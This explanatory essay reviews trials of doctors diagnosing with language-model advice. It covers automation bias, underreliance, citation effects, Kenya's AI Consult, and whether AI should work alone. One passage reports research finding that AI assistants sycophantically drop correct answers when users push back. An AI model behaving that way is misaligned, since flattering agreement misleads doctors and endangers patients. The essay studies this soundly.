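In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual sources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. They listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and what they would do next. Raters scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

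The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed for the result, such as that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested none of these explanations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result now matters mainly as an early sign that doctors can gain little from an adviser that outperforms them.

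Other trials found clearer benefits. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes one in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians, some of whom worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to collaborate.

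Trials take so long to run and publish that even the newest tested models from 2025. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, complex kidney cases with no list of answers to choose from. Doctors in the AI group named their three most likely diagnoses, read a suggestion from GPT-5, and could then revise their diagnoses.

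| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4, two ways of working) | 75% | 85% and 82% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so figures can be compared only within a row. In each row, doctors would have scored higher by copying the model. In the GPT-5 trial, the doctor's initial answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right 178 times. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong, which is underreliance. The trial may overstate how much GPT-5 helps in practice, because the doctors without it had no textbooks or search engines either.

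### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases. Half the doctors received ChatGPT-4o's real recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

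Doctors with the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that had them.

As with the wrong suggestions planted in the mammogram experiment, the harm in practice depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the model errs in 5% of cases, the average loss is 1.4 points. The gain from correct advice can be far larger. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors had similar training. Bentegeac and colleagues report a result of 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without. Bad advice still affected the trained doctors in the later trial,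 but that trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

In the GPT-5 trial, only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This figure does not show how often doctors resist bad advice, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that doctors got right at first, and GPT-5 was probably right in most of those cases too.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted the two situations separately. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The doctors then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and uses a language model to write an answer from the results. They judged whether the passages CORA cited supported its answer, then made a final choice.

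Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on the citations.

| Doctor's first answer and CORA's answer | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

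A cited passage can discuss the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Doctors who mistook such a passage for support usually gave up a correct answer. But telling doctors to ignore citations would remove a useful signal, since CORA was right more often when its citations seemed to support its answer. The comparison rests on only 48 cases of wrong advice. The researchers also did not vary the citations, so doctors may have felt less sure about the questions with convincing citations to begin with.

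### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's first language model tool gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The later version, AI Consult, checks the notes automatically as the clinician enters them and raises a red alert when it finds something that looks wrong or harmful.

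*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with an AI decision support tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

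Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The direction could change because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others. Either difference could be due to chance. The plausible range for the adjusted difference ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely.

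Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. They then judged whether the clinician's response was justified.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Response justified, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Set it aside | 232 | 18 (8%) |

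On this evidence, the clinicians' main failing was relying on the model too little. Some may have had good reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as what a patient could afford. The alerts also cover only visits where the model objected, so we can't tell from them how often a clinician felt reassured because the model had missed a mistake.

Doctors may use a model's assessment without copying it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but a doctor could have relied on it for a close decision without the note showing it.

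### Why these answers are harder to judge than a forecast

A forecaster can compare a prediction of 50 millimetres of rain with other models' predictions and, the next day, with a rain gauge reading. A language model gives a doctor an argument as well as an answer. The argument may help the doctor find a mistake, but it can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. Open-ended questions also allow more kinds of error. A treatment plan may have the right diagnosis but the wrong dose, or it may leave out the test the patient most needs.

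Users also can't see how confident the model is. When a model chooses among four possible answers, it gives each one a probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability of the chosen answer with the confidence people inferred from the model's explanation. The participants were 301 members of the public, and the models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

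The models' own probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78% of the time. People who read the normal explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 to 60% of the time, not much better than guessing. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People did trust an answer less if it began with "I am not sure", but the models' usual explanations did not convey the uncertainty in their probabilities. These models are old, and newer ones may express uncertainty better, but users still have to infer it from prose.

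Unlike a rainfall model's forecast, a language model's answer can also shift towards the opinion of the person asking. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this tendency in five AI assistants of the time, which often abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

A language model's agreement with a doctor's diagnosis is weaker evidence if the doctor mentioned the diagnosis first. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis and asks a model without mentioning it. If the model names that diagnosis 80% of the time when the diagnosis is correct and 10% of the time when it is wrong, a match should raise the doctor's confidence to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.03) = 95%. Suppose instead that the doctor mentions the diagnosis first, and the model agrees 95% of the time when the diagnosis is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement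 should then raise the doctor's confidence only to 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.18) = 79%.

None of these trials with doctors measured this effect. Bentegeac and colleagues and Chanda and colleagues showed each doctor an answer prepared in advance, so it could not change in response to the doctor's opinion. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues wrote their own prompts, and AI Consult used the clinicians' own notes as input, so in both trials the model's input could have revealed what the doctor thought.

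### Can trust rest on a track record?

Hurricane forecasters had good reason to rely on Google DeepMind's track forecasts because the National Hurricane Center had checked many of them against the paths the storms took. A doctor can have the same kind of reason to trust a language model only if similar questions recur, outcomes are known soon, someone checks its answers against those outcomes, the model stays the same, and users can recognise its failures.

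A dermatologist who asks a language model only about rashes will see similar questions recur, but the model's record on one task may not apply to the next. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 cases. The models did well at naming the final diagnosis and worst at differential diagnosis, listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Every model failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate list, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital system behind the study.

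Doctors do ask for these lists. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with German trainees in general practice, one of whom said they often used a model to see what they had not yet thought of: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." That is a sensible way to use an incomplete list, because one new idea can be valuable even if the model has left out others. A model's correct final diagnosis in an earlier case is not a good reason to assume that its list is complete.

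Doctors often can't tell from patients' outcomes whether a model's advice was good, because the outcomes come too late or provide too little information. In the Kenyan trial, about 98% of patients had no treatment failure whether or not their clinician had the model, and each clinical officer had on average about two patients whose treatment failed during the 12 weeks. Two failures are too few to judge the advice by, and the recoveries are weak evidence because most of those patients would have recovered anyway.

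Some tasks give much faster feedback. In a 2023 trial described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients using it reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The dose has to be reconsidered every few days, and a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last answer was good. Programmers also get quick feedback when they run code written by a language model, though their tests can miss faults. A farmer who asks a chatbot when to sow has to wait until the harvest to see how the advice worked out.

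Tracking how often the advice is right also takes more work than it does in meteorology. Goh and colleagues needed doctors to grade each answer, and the graders' agreement was substantial but far from perfect (0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). A hospital would have to record the question, the advice, the doctor's own view and what turned out to be wrong with the patient. Penda made a start by checking 100 randomly chosen cases before it developed its tool further.

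Frequent releases make it hard to keep a record of a model's accuracy up to date. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 85% accuracy with an old model to 90% with a new one, a hospital would need nearly 700 scored answers from each. At 20 answers per working day, that would take about seven weeks per model.

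A hospital doesn't have to adopt every release. Chanda and colleagues used Meta's Llama 4 Scout partly because anyone can download it and keep running the same version. But a hospital that keeps an old version misses improvements, and an old model with a well-documented record may be worse than a new one without a record.

Clinicians can recognise some kinds of bad advice more easily than others. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Kenyan clinical officer named Njeri credited AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. She heard the abnormal sound through her own stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. A suggestion to check something is fairly safe to accept, because the clinician soon finds out whether it was useful and loses only a little time if it wasn't. Reassurance that nothing is wrong gives the clinician nothing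 to check, and a citation that only looks relevant can make a wrong answer harder to spot.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones when its explanations conveyed how confident it was, but their own answers were no more accurate. The study simulated such explanations by keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had nothing better to rely on when the model was unsure. Specialists would have their own knowledge, but radiologists in an earlier experiment saw an AI's probabilities and still gained nothing on average, so stating a probability may not be enough for them either.

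Having doctors record their own view first doesn't guarantee good decisions here, just as it didn't with medical images. The doctors in the trial by Chanda and colleagues answered first and still gave up correct answers when a citation looked convincing. Some doctors may also put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. In the GPT-5 trial, doctors who were about to see the model's suggestion were initially right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for doctors who worked without it. Chance or other differences between the groups could explain this gap, but a hospital that has doctors answer first should check for reduced effort.

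Doctors can't give a first answer of their own before seeing the advice if it arrives during the conversation with the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that made suggestions while doctors were still asking questions and forming ideas. The study reported a sign of overreliance.

Scoring a model's past advice in the hospital that uses it has the best rationale but little direct evidence. None of these trials tested whether doctors use a model better after seeing its record in their own hospital, although local tests of sepsis alerts showed how misleading a developer's figures can be. A hospital could keep the work manageable by focusing on cases where doctors and the model disagree. If they disagree in 20% of 1,000 cases, the hospital has 200 to review. It should add a random sample of the other 800, because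 doctors and models sometimes make the same mistake. Chanda and colleagues recommend that evaluations report results separately for disagreements, especially those in which the model is wrong.

Restricting a model to tasks on which it has been tested makes its track record more relevant. CORA's developers restricted their evaluation to questions for which the system rated the evidence it had found as sufficient, which were 45.5% of the main set. Under the same restriction, a doctor would get no advice on the rest, which may be the questions where help is most welcome. The restriction also doesn't remove the danger that citations will make a wrong answer convincing, since every wrong answer in the trial with doctors had passed it.

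A hospital could set different rules for different uses of a model's advice. Doctors might use the model freely for ideas about what to check, but follow its advice on a dose or on sending a patient home only if it has a good record at that hospital on that kind of question. This arrangement follows from the evidence, though nobody has tested it in a trial.

### The objection that doctors make strong models worse

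All these remedies assume that a doctor should have the final say. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on some, perhaps many, medical tasks by 2030.

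Medical Economics summarises the essay's evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. The essay also cites the pooled experiments on people working with AI. Pairing the two improved on the people's results where people had been better than the AI, but fell short of the AI's results where the AI had been better. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

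The trials with doctors support part of this argument. In every trial in the table above, doctors who used a model scored lower than the model alone. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who changed the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Experts in Kenya thought clinicians were justified in only 18 of the 232 cases where they disregarded the advice.

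But almost all the evidence for AI working alone comes from written cases or simulated patients. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient, decided what matters and left out the rest. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, also warns against treating better diagnoses on paper as better care. In the Kenyan trial, using the model improved what clinicians wrote in the notes but did not clearly reduce treatment failures, so the trial gives no clear evidence that patients gain when clinicians use the model either.

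Real clinics have only begun to test such systems. In a 2026 study at a Boston clinic, 98 patients described their symptoms to a Google chatbot before an appointment. Its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Live Well News reported in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. In up to six conversations, they stepped in to correct the chatbot or supply something it had left out. The researchers did not compare these patients with others who had not used the chatbot, and Google's parent company paid for the study.

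John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios that doctors "have to be in the loop" because health care is for people (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). That may be a good reason to keep doctors involved, but it isn't evidence against the claim that they cause harm when they override the models.

A model's average accuracy does not show which of its answers are safe to accept. Suppose a model is right on 98% of 900 routine questions and 68% of 100 unusual ones, or 95% overall, while a doctor is right on 85% of each kind. If the doctor decided every question, accuracy would fall to 85%, but if the doctor decided only the unusual ones, it would rise to 96.7%. If the model were instead right on 95% of both kinds, its average would be the same, but leaving the unusual questions to the doctor would lower accuracy to 94%. Average accuracy also gives a missed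 heart attack the same weight as an unnecessary skin cream.

To act on this, a hospital needs to know in advance which questions are unusual. It could start by recording each time a doctor overrides the model, finding out later whether the doctor was right, and sorting the results by type of question. The hospital could then ask for a second opinion before a doctor overrides the model on the types of question where overrides are usually wrong. If overrides are usually right for a type of question, a doctor should review the model's answers before they reach patients.
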